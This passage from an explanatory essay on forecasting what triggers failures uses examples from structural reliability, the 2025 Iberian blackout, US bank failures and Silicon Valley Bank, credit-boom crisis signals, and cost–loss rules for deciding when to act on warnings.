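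The method gives the size of the load but not its origin, so 128 tonnes could be snow, or rainwater behind a blocked drain. It can also miss other ways the building could fail if the search ends at the nearest point. For example, if a wall under the same roof has a β of 1.6, the search would find the roof's 6.9% chance of failing but miss the wall's 5.5% chance.

Banks use a similar search, the reverse stress test, which British regulators began to require after the financial crisis. The bank assumes that its business has become unviable and looks for events that could have caused this, whereas in an ordinary stress test it assumes an event, such as a recession, and calculates the losses.

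Suppose a bank becomes unviable if it loses $4 billion. It loses $0.2 billion for each 1% fall in house prices and $1 billion for each percentage point that interest rates rise. A 20% fall in house prices alone would ruin it, and so would a four-point rise in rates. If the standard deviations are 8% for house prices and 1.5 points for rates, each of these is a move of at least 2.5 standard deviations. The smallest combined move that would ruin the bank is only 1.8 standard deviations, with house prices falling 11% and rates rising 1.9 points. Two moderate shocks together are therefore the more likely trigger, and a bank that tested one extreme at a time would miss them.

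That result assumes the two shocks are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 between falling prices and rising rates, the chance of ruin rises from 3.4% to 6.8%. The search also covers only the losses in the bank's model, which may leave out fraud or a computer failure. The managers who choose the scenario also have a motive to pick one so extreme that nobody will expect them to prepare for it.

### How finely to divide the causes

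Engineers could foresee that a ship might strike the Key Bridge, but not that a badly fitted wire would lead to the strike. The level of detail in a forecast also changes which trigger looks most likely.

Suppose a port has recorded 40 ships going off course: 20 lost power, 12 lost steering and 8 had a crew error. Loss of power is the most likely trigger, at 50%. An analyst who splits the power failures into fuel (7), wiring (7) and cooling (6) will report from the same records that loss of steering is the most likely trigger, at 30%. Naming the most likely trigger therefore means little without listing the categories it was chosen from.

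Finer classes are also harder to estimate because each contains fewer events. If events arrive at random, the relative error in a rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events, which is 16% for all 40 ships, 38% for the seven wiring faults, and 100% for a cause seen once.

A reasonable rule is to split a class only if the planner would act differently on the parts, and to stop when a part has fewer than about ten recorded events, where the error reaches a third. The right classes therefore depend on the planner. A barrier in front of a pier stops a ship whether the ship's wiring or its captain failed, so the bridge owner can keep all 40 in one class, though she may need to separate ships from barges because they hit with different force. A shipping company needs to separate wiring failures from crew errors because it chooses between inspecting switchboards and training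 crews. If its own record is too short to divide, it can first pool records with other companies.

### Causes that nobody has listed

The shares in a list of triggers add up to 100% only because the analyst has left out everything else. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate what is missing while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War. Applied to failures, the Good–Turing estimate is

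chance that the next failure has a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / all failures recorded.

If an operator has recorded 40 failures and six causes appear only once, the estimated chance that the next failure will have a new cause is 6/40, or 15%. If each of the 40 failures is treated in turn as the last, six would have had a new cause, because their causes appear nowhere else in the record.

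If the pumping station's operator had this record, the shares of the three listed triggers would fall to 25.5%, 8.5% and 51%, leaving 15% for something new. The total failure rate would also rise, from 0.10 to about 0.118 a year, because the listed triggers would account for only 85% of it.

The estimate assumes that failures are independent, that the chance of each cause stays the same over time, and that the operator records every failure and sorts them all by the same rule. New equipment breaks the second assumption, since it can introduce causes whose chances can't be estimated from past failures. The estimate also depends on how finely the operator sorts. If she files 40 failures under the exact part that broke, and each part appears only once, the estimate is 100%, but if she files them all under "equipment", it is zero. She should therefore choose classes she would act on, and fix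 them before counting.

An estimate based on forty failures is also imprecise. If five other causes appear twice each, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to a third. Still, 15% is a better working figure than the zero that an unadjusted list implies.

### What brings bridges down

Bridges often fail from causes other than the loads that designers study most. AASHTO's engineers set the safety factors in its current design code by aiming for a β of about 3.5 for girders carrying their own weight and traffic. *Analysis of Recent Bridge Failures in the United States* (Wardhana and Hadipriono, 2003) covers 503 failures between 1989 and 2000. Floods and scour, in which moving water washes away the soil around a foundation, caused about 53% of them, collisions about 12%, and overloading about 9%.

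Scour removes a bridge's capacity from below rather than adding load as a heavy truck does, so the bridge can keep its whole calculated margin for traffic until the river undermines a pier. AASHTO's code tells designers to check for scour, but the β of 3.5 does not cover it.

The code may still emphasize the right loads. Overloading may cause a small share of failures because engineers have guarded against it so thoroughly, and that share would rise if girders were weaker. The 1993 Midwestern floods also raised the share caused by water during this period. For the owner of an existing bridge, though, the record is a better guide to the next trigger than the code is, because it shows which failures still happen despite the code.

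### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Their *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (March 2026) describes the event as the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first ever from overvoltage.

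Spain's main grid runs at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can damage equipment, so protective relays disconnect, or "trip", a power plant when the voltage rises above a set level. Operators control voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing any work. A plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage.

The security rules required the Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one component. Gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants had to adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage near a target. Wind and solar plants had to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. The rules allowed the voltage to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their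 age. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which plants could disconnect was therefore 5 kV for some plants and zero for others.

About half an hour before the collapse, from 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung back and forth 0.63 times a second. The panel traced this oscillation to unstable converters in southern Spain. A slower oscillation across much of the European grid followed from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators cut exports to France and switched power lines back in, and both oscillations died away. But both measures also raised the voltage, the first by leaving lines lightly loaded and the second by adding lines. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) adds that operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down.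 Operators then asked for another gas plant to help control the voltage, but it could not be ready before 14:00.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb; over the next 48 seconds large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
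| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

Each loss of output raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that the 500 MW cut alone removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption, because the plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. The Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars. When it tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, well within the limit, so the overvoltage was probably on the plant's side. Such transformers can adjust their turns ratio to compensate, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment, according to the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula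 incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry.

Nobody could have intervened by hand in time. About 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and operators needed time to switch in the rest. *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination* (ECO News, 2026) reports that the panel's coordinator, Klaus Kaschnitz, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, 21 seconds after the Granada trip. The automatic defences then disconnected pumps and customers, a response designed for a shortage of power, but shedding demand raised the voltage further.

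The panel found no single cause. If a trigger is an event that another could have replaced, the Granada trip is the best candidate, because voltage was rising across the country and other plants were close to their limits. Even with hindsight, the details are incomplete. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that missing recordings kept it from finding out why some plants had tripped.

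Red Eléctrica counts the events differently. It lists 18 circumstances and numbers twelve of them as though each were the loss of one more component, to show how far the day went beyond what the rules required the grid to survive. Red Eléctrica itself explains that each disconnection raised the voltage and so caused others, which means the events were not independent. A forecaster who treated them as independent, with a 10% chance each, would calculate a one-in-a-trillion chance of all twelve happening together and conclude that the cascade couldn't happen. She should instead treat such a cascade as one failure with one trigger.

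### What was visible before the blackout

Red Eléctrica maintains that at noon there were "no signs or indications that could have remotely predicted the events that followed". It ran the grid, so it has an interest in that conclusion. EPRI's review lists many signs, but the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for it. They have an interest too, because Red Eléctrica blames conventional plants, the kind they run, for absorbing too little reactive power. The most useful evidence is therefore what neither side disputes.

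The published rules left only a thin margin between permitted voltages and those at which plants disconnect. Overvoltage had also disconnected about 1,000 MW of generation in Spain in July 2021, when a fault in France cut Iberia off from the European grid, according to EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025). On 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout, the voltage in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV in places, and some large customers lost their connection. On the 28th, a rapid voltage rise just after 11:00 tripped two railway transformers near Zaragoza. Red Eléctrica calls this a possible "prelude" to the later trips.

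The operator also knew that wind and solar plants were not helping to control the voltage, and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules, according to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) by UKERC, a British energy research centre. Voltage control therefore depended more on conventional plants, and on 28 April fewer of them were running for that purpose than on any earlier day of 2025. One had become unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it.

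Other weaknesses were much harder to see. Some plants had relays set to trip below the voltages they were supposed to withstand, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Thousands of rooftop solar systems, which operators could neither monitor nor control, also switched off as the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica acknowledges in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that it had planned the day assuming every plant would follow the rules. Its calculated margin was therefore larger than the real one.

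Alarm thresholds were also a poor guide. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). In Spain the voltage stayed above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids did not qualify. The oscillations before it did not qualify either.

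A forecaster in mid-April 2025 could reasonably have ranked a fast voltage rise that trips plants in southern Spain high among the possible triggers. She could not have named the Granada transformer or the date, since the grid had survived a higher voltage on 22 April. According to ECO News, the panel's spokespeople said that voltage control had not been mandatory for all plants because overvoltage had never caused an incident. That reasoning relied only on the record of past blackouts. A record of smaller failures, such as tripped plants and disconnected customers, would have included several cases of overvoltage and given the operator far more events to count. The panel now recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection.

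Soon after Europe recorded its first blackout caused by overvoltage, it recorded another. North Macedonia lost power in May 2025, and Balkan Green Energy News reports that ENTSO-E's investigators found overvoltage was the cause.

Operators can now search for this kind of trigger in advance. Standard checks simulate the loss of a component and calculate the voltages on the main grid after the grid has settled. Albustami and Taha instead calculate the voltage at each plant's relay during the seconds after a disturbance, and predict which plants will trip next. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, their method flagged every event that set off further trips within the relays' reaction time. They designed it after the blackout, knowing what to look for, so its success does not show that anyone would have caught the danger in time. The method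 also needs each plant's true relay settings. Where those are missing, it can only mark the plant as not confirmed safe.

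## Banks: what balance sheets predict and what they miss

Bank supervisors have thousands of failures to study, whereas Spain's grid operator had no record of overvoltage blackouts before April 2025. Most of the failed banks had filed accounts for years beforehand, so researchers can test Bernanke's advice to look for vulnerabilities by checking whether anyone could have used the accounts to find the weak banks in time. The accounts are less useful for forecasting the date of a failure, partly because depositors can read a forecast and withdraw their money before that date.

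### A bank's two margins

Suppose a bank has $10 million in cash and $90 million in loans, and owes its depositors $90 million. The $10 million difference between what it owns and what it owes is its capital, the owners' stake, which is its margin against losses. If more than $10 million of the loans are not repaid, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. The cash is its margin against withdrawals. If depositors ask for more than $10 million this week, the bank runs out of money even if every borrower will eventually repay.

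A shortfall in either margin can reduce the other. A bank that needs cash quickly has to sell loans at a discount, which reduces its capital. Losses on loans give depositors a reason to withdraw their money. When many of them do so at once, which is called a run, a weak bank can fail within days.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, a review of the evidence, describe this with a simple model. Write *C* for cash, *L* for loans, *D* for deposits and θ for the amount the bank will eventually collect on each dollar it has lent. If the bank runs out of cash, a receiver takes over to wind it up, and the loans lose a share ρ of their value. Then

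the bank is insolvent whatever depositors do if θ < (*D* − *C*) / *L*

a run can bring it down if θ < (*D* − *C*) / ((1 − ρ)*L*)

With a ρ of 10%, the thresholds for the example bank are 89 and 99 cents on the dollar. If it will collect less than 89 cents, it fails even without a run. If it will collect 99 cents or more, it could repay everyone even after a run. In between, it fails only if depositors run. If it could borrow 95% of the value of its loans from other banks, the upper threshold would fall to 94 cents, so fewer sound banks would be at risk.

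### Why depositors run

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how a run could destroy a sound bank. Banks pay depositors in order of arrival, so a depositor should rush to withdraw first if she expects the others to withdraw, and leave her money in the bank if she expects them to stay. Either expectation comes true if enough depositors share it, and nothing on the balance sheet determines which one they will share. Runs could therefore happen at random, and a forecaster could only estimate their yearly chance from the number of past runs.

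Later models tie runs more closely to the bank's condition. In a 2005 model by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner, each depositor has slightly different information about the bank's loans. A depositor with terrible news withdraws whatever the others do. One with slightly better news realises that others may have heard worse and will withdraw, so she withdraws too. The same reasoning applies to depositors with better and better news, up to a threshold somewhere between 89 and 99 cents for the example bank. Runs then hit only weak banks, although some of them would have survived without one.

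Both models assume that depositors monitor their bank. If $80 million of the example bank's deposits belong to people who never check on it, withdrawals by the other depositors cannot exhaust its cash. The bank can then stay open long after it becomes insolvent, and an outsider can predict the failure from its accounts.

These theories imply different patterns in the accounts of failed banks. If runs on healthy banks cause most failures, the accounts should show little sign of trouble in advance. If alert depositors run at the first bad news, the accounts should show weakness only shortly before failure. If depositors are inattentive, the weakness should be visible for years beforehand.

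### What American bank accounts show

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) uses the accounts of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which 5,120 failed. The early data cover only nationally chartered banks, and the data from 1959 onwards cover all commercial banks. Comparing the two periods is useful because the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) began insuring deposits in 1934. Before then, ordinary depositors could lose their savings if they were slow to withdraw them.

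Banks that failed had usually grown quickly first. Between ten and three years before failure, their assets increased by 34% after inflation, mainly through lending, and then they shrank. In the modern period, the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying rose by about 10 percentage points in the five years before failure, and capital fell by 8% of assets. Failing banks also came to depend on noncore funding, such as fixed-term deposits and loans from other institutions, which costs more than ordinary deposits and whose providers react faster to bad news.

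Correia and colleagues predicted failures by combining profits, noncore funding, growth over the past three years, the bank's age, and the state of the economy. To imitate a real forecast, they predicted each year's failures using only earlier data. The table shows each forecast's score, which is the area under the curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Forecast horizon | 1863–1934 | 1959–2024 |
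|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.851 | 0.945 |
| 3 years | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| 5 years | 0.775 | 0.805 |

These scores are high, especially for such simple measures. Forecasts of national financial crises from credit and asset prices typically score between 0.65 and 0.75. The signs are also visible years ahead, which fits inattentive depositors better than very alert depositors or random runs. Some of the modern accuracy probably comes from supervisors being slow to close failing banks, since a failing bank is easier to identify the longer it stays open after first reporting bad accounts.

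The chance of failure rises steeply among the weakest banks. Banks in the worst 5% for both profits and noncore funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years in both the early and modern periods, compared with averages of 2.5% and 1% respectively.

Equally weak banks are more likely to fail in some periods than in others because economic shocks differ. Using an earlier version of the data, Liberty Street Economics' *Why Do Banks Fail?* (2024) puts the weakest banks' chance of failing within three years at 14% in 1865–1904, 42% in the Great Depression and 26% in the modern period.

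### What remains uncertain about a flagged bank

Even in the weakest group, 73% of banks survived the next three years. If their failure rate were constant, it would be about 10% a year, and the average time to failure would be nine and a half years.

As with earthquakes, a warning system that covers all banks would mostly raise false alarms. In the modern data, a forecaster who accepts false alarms for 10% of the surviving banks can catch 92% of the failures a year ahead. But in a typical year only about 34 in 10,000 banks fail, so she would flag 31 banks that fail and 997 that survive. Only about one alarm in 33 would be correct. Such alarms are reliable enough for deciding which banks to inspect first, but not for deciding which to close.

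The method also misses some failures. Even with more detailed models for each era, slightly over half of the banks that failed before deposit insurance had a predicted three-year failure risk of 20% or less in the year before they failed.

Balance sheets are least useful for predicting when a bank will fail. An insolvent bank can keep operating until it runs out of cash or someone closes it. Before 1934, a run often determined the date, or the owners closed the bank to limit their losses. Since then, supervisors have usually decided when to close a bank, and they often wait. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, the rate of bank failures peaked in 2010.

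Forecasts are more useful for the whole country than for one bank, because individual errors partly cancel. When Correia and colleagues averaged their forecasts for individual banks, the average explained 40% of the year-to-year variation in the national failure rate, and 81% since 1970. The average underestimated the failures of 1930 to 1933, so something beyond the banks' earlier weaknesses made the Depression worse.

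### Whether runs bring down sound banks

Before deposit insurance, failing banks lost an average of 14% of their deposits between their last accounts and closing, and a quarter of them lost more than 20%, so runs were common. But in their review, Correia and colleagues show that banks that failed with a run had deteriorated as much beforehand as banks that failed without one. This is strong evidence against the idea that random runs on healthy banks caused most failures.

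Balance sheets can help predict which banks will fail, but they do not show whether the weak banks would have survived without a run. To investigate this, Correia and colleagues looked at how much money receivers recovered, which on average covered 75% of what the failed banks owed. A bank whose receiver recovered less than it owed may still have been solvent before the run. Suppose a bank owed $90 million and its receiver collected $75 million. If closing the bank destroyed 20% of the value of its assets, they would have been worth about $94 million had it stayed open, and the run would have caused a solvent bank to fail.

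Nobody can observe how much value a bank's closure destroys. Runs on solvent banks account for 8% of failures before deposit insurance if closure destroys no value, and 22% if it destroys 20%. Correia and colleagues consider both assumptions extreme, so such runs were probably a minor cause of failure, though 22% is not a strict upper limit.

Bank examiners at the time also rarely blamed runs, listing a run or a shortage of cash as the cause of fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. But their records are incomplete for the Depression, when runs may have mattered most.

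Sound banks did suffer runs, but they usually survived. The same three economists found newspaper reports of more than 4,000 runs between 1863 and 1934. Some banks calmed their depositors by having truckloads of cash delivered in plain view. Others borrowed from fellow banks or raised money from their owners. In severe panics, banks stopped paying out until examiners had checked their books, and the solvent ones reopened. The data count these banks as survivors because no receiver took over, although a shopkeeper who couldn't pay her suppliers for a month might have considered her bank to have failed.

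There is also some evidence that cash alone can save banks. During the Depression, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta lent generously to troubled banks, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis did not. Fewer banks suspended business in Atlanta's district. If cash shortages had only closed banks that would have failed anyway, the loans should have made less difference.

The review relies heavily on its authors' own data, so it isn't an independent check of *Failing Banks*. Studies of other periods provide good support for the link between weak accounts and failure, but other researchers still need to confirm the estimate of 8% to 22%.

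### Why more capital has not meant fewer crises

*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) found no association between higher bank capital and fewer crises in data from 17 countries since 1870. Such an association would be expected if weak banks fail more often. The paper did find that countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster after a crisis, because lending resumed more readily.

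Both findings can hold if banks that take larger risks also hold more capital. Suppose bank losses have a standard deviation of 2% of assets in a low-risk country and 4% in a high-risk one, and the average bank holds capital of 6% and 12% of assets respectively. In both countries the average bank is three standard deviations from insolvency, so β is 3 and the chance of failure is the same. A comparison of the two countries would therefore show no link between capital and failure. But a bank in the high-risk country with only 8% capital has a β of 2, and if losses follow a bell curve, it is about 17 times as likely to fail as the average bank there.

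The example also fits the faster recovery. After a loss of two standard deviations, banks in the cautious country would have 2% capital left, and banks in the bold one would have 4%. Banks with more capital left can start lending again sooner.

National averages can also hide a few large, weak banks, and capital often looks healthy late in a boom, before the bad loans show up in the accounts. Governments introduced deposit insurance and emergency lending during the same period, which may have masked the effect of changes in capital.

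Some disagreement remains. Correia and colleagues report that higher capital predicts fewer failures and fewer crises in the United States. The two studies cover different countries and use different definitions and measures, and a bank's profits and funding are not the same as its capital ratio. A planner can reasonably use a bank's accounts to compare it with similar banks, but should not assume that a country whose banks hold twice the capital has half the risk of a crisis.

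### Silicon Valley Bank

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from almost zero to more than 4.5%. Higher rates reduce the market value of existing bonds and mortgages because new ones pay more. In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated that American banks' assets were worth $2.2 trillion less than their accounts showed, nearly as much as all the banks' capital combined. Accounting rules let banks leave most of these losses out of their accounts if they planned to keep the assets.

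Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, had about $200 billion in assets and $15 billion in capital. In a simplified calculation from slides on the study, Jiang and colleagues assume that its assets lost 3.8% of their value for each percentage point that rates rose. A three-point rise would reduce the assets' value by about $23 billion. A gain of about $2 billion on the deposit side would reduce the loss to $21 billion, which is still more than the bank's capital.

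Yet more than 500 other banks had larger losses relative to their size than Silicon Valley Bank, and about one in ten had less capital. Silicon Valley Bank stood out for its depositors. 92.5% of its deposits were uninsured because they exceeded the FDIC's $250,000 limit. Many of the depositors also knew each other through the same investors, so news spread quickly among them. On 9 March 2023, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, more than a fifth of all deposits, and the bank failed the next day.

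The measures in *Failing Banks* would probably have given only a weak warning. They use reported profits, which left out most of the loss, and they count fixed-term deposits as risky funding but not uninsured deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. A supervisor who looked for the loss and the uninsured deposits could have found both in public data.

The bank also does not fit the older models of runs well, because 62% of its assets were cash and securities that it could sell quickly. Jiang and colleagues model a run in which the bank can sell everything at the market price. Suppose a bank has $10 billion in cash, $90 billion in bonds that pay 3% forever, and $90 billion in deposits on which it pays 3%. When market rates rise to 4%, the bonds lose a quarter of their value, or $22.5 billion. But the bank still pays depositors only 3%, which is worth $22.5 billion to it if they stay.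 Each dollar that leaves costs the bank 25 cents. With $10 billion of capital, it can lose $40 billion in deposits and remain solvent. If $80 billion is uninsured, the bank survives as long as depositors withdraw no more than half of that money.

Jiang and colleagues then calculated which real banks could still cover their insured deposits if a given share of uninsured depositors left:

| Uninsured depositors who leave | Banks unable to cover insured deposits | Combined assets |
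|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | $210 billion |
| 30% | 106 | $250 billion |
| 50% | 186 | $300 billion |
| 100% | 1,619 | $4.9 trillion |

By early 2024, only a few banks had failed, the best known being Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic. The calculation that identified the 186 banks was a stress test rather than a forecast. It assumed that half of uninsured deposits would be withdrawn, and most of these banks never faced withdrawals on that scale, so most should not be counted as false alarms. Correia and colleagues cite a count of 22 banks that suffered runs in 2023. Jiang and colleagues say they cannot give the probability of a run because they have no good theory of what triggers one.

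The government also changed the outcome. The FDIC extended its protection to uninsured deposits after Silicon Valley Bank failed, and the Federal Reserve offered banks loans against their bonds at face value, so banks no longer had to sell them at a loss. Nobody knows how many of the 186 banks would have failed without these measures.

The list also must have missed at least one of the large banks that failed. In slides on the same study, Matvos, Jiang and colleagues put the failed banks' assets at $532 billion, while the 186 listed banks together had about $300 billion. Another of the study's measures tests when a bank's reported capital would run out. By that measure, Silicon Valley Bank would fail if 50% of its uninsured depositors left, and First Republic if 70% did. Like a reverse stress test, this shows how large a run would make the bank fail, but not how likely such a run is.

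### Credit booms and national crises

Booms weaken many banks at once, so they may also help predict crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It places a country in a "red zone" if, over the past three years, growth in business borrowing ranked in the top fifth of the data and growth in share prices ranked in the top third. A second red zone applies the same test to household borrowing and house prices.

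| Situation | Chance of a crisis within one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 13% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 14% | 37% |
| Neither credit nor prices growing fast | — | About 7% |

The average chance of a crisis in any one year was 4%. A red zone therefore raises the risk a great deal, but most red zones are not followed by a crisis within three years. Only 64% of crises came within three years after a red zone in the same country. Germany was far from either zone in 2007 but had a crisis in 2008, as booms in other countries collapsed.

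The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. A forecast of a crisis within three years would have been wrong if made in 2002 or 2003 and right if made from 2004 to 2006. After two failed warnings, many people would have stopped listening. When Greenwood and colleagues also took booms abroad into account, their estimate of the probability of a US crisis rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Those estimates described the danger better than any single date would have.

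Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 crisis, has said that the cause, timing and severity of such crises are unpredictable. These results are evidence against the idea that crises come without warning, but not against his claim that their timing is unpredictable. They also don't show which bank or market will fail first.

### Why a believed date would bring the run forward

Unlike a landslide, a bank run is affected by public forecasts because depositors respond to them. This limits how precise such forecasts can be.

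If all of a bank's depositors believe that it will suffer a fatal run on Friday, each will plan to withdraw on Thursday, before the others. But they can all work this out, so they will plan to withdraw on Wednesday instead, then Tuesday, and so on. The run therefore happens as soon as people believe the forecast. A correct forecast of the date would stay correct only if it were kept secret or people didn't believe it.

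Even a forecast that gives only a probability of failure can cause a bank to fail. Before deposit insurance, depositors lost an average of 34% of their money when a bank failed. If a bank had a 10% chance of failing each year, a depositor could therefore expect to lose about 3.4% of her savings a year. Unless the bank pays that much extra interest, she is better off moving her money, and if enough depositors withdraw for this reason, the bank fails immediately.

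Banks' financial accounts predicted failures years ahead partly because depositors did not act on them. Correia and colleagues estimate that between a fifth and a half of failing banks would have had to pay more than 5% a year in extra interest to compensate depositors for the risk, and hardly any bank paid that much. If depositors start to use such forecasts, weak banks will fail sooner after their first bad accounts, leaving less warning. Deposit insurance weakens this effect because insured depositors have little reason to care about the forecasts.

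Publishing a forecast that a bank will fail can also cause a failure that would not otherwise have happened. A bank that will collect 95 cents on each dollar of loans might survive for decades, but if a respected economist predicts its collapse, depositors could run and force it to close. Jiang and colleagues left the names out of their chart of vulnerable banks, partly to avoid making the banks' situation worse.

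A forecast can also prevent the failure it predicts. If a supervisor responds to a private warning by making the bank raise capital, and the bank survives, the warning looks like a false alarm. Anyone who scores such warnings should therefore record what people did in response, and compare flagged banks that got help with similar flagged banks that did not.

### The Bank of England on AI borrowing

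In November 2026 the Bank of England warned about corporate borrowing to build AI data centres. According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the largest cloud-computing companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that the arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue.

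In its July report, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026), the Bank had already described a possible trigger. It said that a reassessment of AI's prospects could cause share prices to fall, and that borrowing by investors might amplify the fall. A mild version of this happened before the November report, when doubts about AI companies helped push major share indices down by about 4% to 6% in three months, with little effect on other markets. This kind of shock can therefore occur without causing a crisis, and nobody has measured how large a fall the system can withstand.

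The press accounts of the warning give neither a date nor a probability. The red zones are one way to estimate a probability, but they may not suit this boom because they measure the borrowing of all businesses in a country relative to its economy. A few very large companies could borrow dangerously fast without pushing the national figure into the top fifth.

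## Protecting a system when the trigger is unknown

A planner may know that a bank or a bridge is fragile without knowing what will break it or when, but she still has to decide how much to spend on protection. If she has a specific warning, such as a slope that has started to slide faster, she can take a temporary measure. If the danger is the same every year, as with a bridge pier too weak to withstand a ship collision, she needs permanent protection and uses a different rule to decide how much to buy.

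### When to act on a warning

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avoid a loss of *L* if the failure came within the forecast horizon. If *p* is the probability of failure within that horizon, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

*p* > *C* / *L*

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson apply this to weather forecasts. If the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

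The rule often justifies acting on small probabilities. If evacuating a village for a week costs $2 million and would avoid a loss of $100 million, the authorities should evacuate once the chance of a landslide that week passes 2%. The policy would still be right even though 49 in 50 evacuations at that probability would prove unnecessary. *L* includes only the losses that the precaution prevents, so for the evacuation of Blatten it could include the residents' lives but not their houses.

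The forecast also has to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If a warning system gives only alarms, the chance of failure after an alarm can be estimated from how often failures followed past alarms. About one in 33 alarms for American banks was followed by a failure within the year, so each alarm means roughly a 3% chance of failure in that time. A precaution is then worth taking if it costs less than about 3% of the loss it would prevent.

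Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and saves $100 million if the bank would otherwise have failed. Among 10,000 banks, 34 fail in a typical year, so never inspecting costs $3.4 billion. Inspecting the 1,028 banks that raise an alarm costs about $1.03 billion, and the three failures without an alarm cost another $0.3 billion. The alarms therefore save about $2.1 billion, or 62% of what a perfect forecast would save. If each inspection cost $5 million, following the alarms would cost $5.4 billion, more than never inspecting, and the supervisor would do better to ignore them. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) likewise compares forecasts with the cheaper of always acting and never acting.

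False alarms can do more harm than wasting a precaution, because people stop obeying warnings. A village that has evacuated four times for nothing may not leave the fifth time. Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the calculation and found that the best threshold for a warning can then be higher than *C*/*L*.

The rule also shows why temporary measures suit short periods. The Key Bridge had a 0.29% chance of collapsing in a given year, and replacing it will cost about $5.2 billion, so closing it for a year would have avoided an expected loss of about $15 million. According to gCaptain's *Record $2.25 Billion Settlement Reached in Baltimore Key Bridge Collapse Case*, the collapse forced more than 34,000 vehicles a day onto other routes. If each detour cost a driver more than about $1.20, closing the bridge for a year would have cost more than the expected loss it avoided.

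### How much permanent protection to buy

A planner should keep adding permanent protection until the cost of the last addition equals the expected loss it removes. If an addition lowers the yearly failure rate by Δ*h* and lasts indefinitely, its value today is

Δ*h* × *L* / *r*

where *r* is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the planner marks down future savings.

The estimated cost of a new Key Bridge has risen several times. Days after the collapse, officials estimated $1.7 billion, based on the 1970s bridge and without any design work. In November 2025 the Maryland Transportation Authority put the cost at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion. According to WTOP's *Maryland transportation officials hold firm on $5.2 billion price tag* (2026), the state's transportation secretary told legislators in 2026 that the higher end was still the best estimate, although some estimates of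 the contractor's asking price went as high as $9 billion.

If the owner had reduced the yearly chance of collapse from 0.002921 to the recommended limit of 0.0001, the expected loss would have fallen by $14.7 million a year, given a replacement cost of $5.2 billion. The table shows what this would have been worth as a lump sum.

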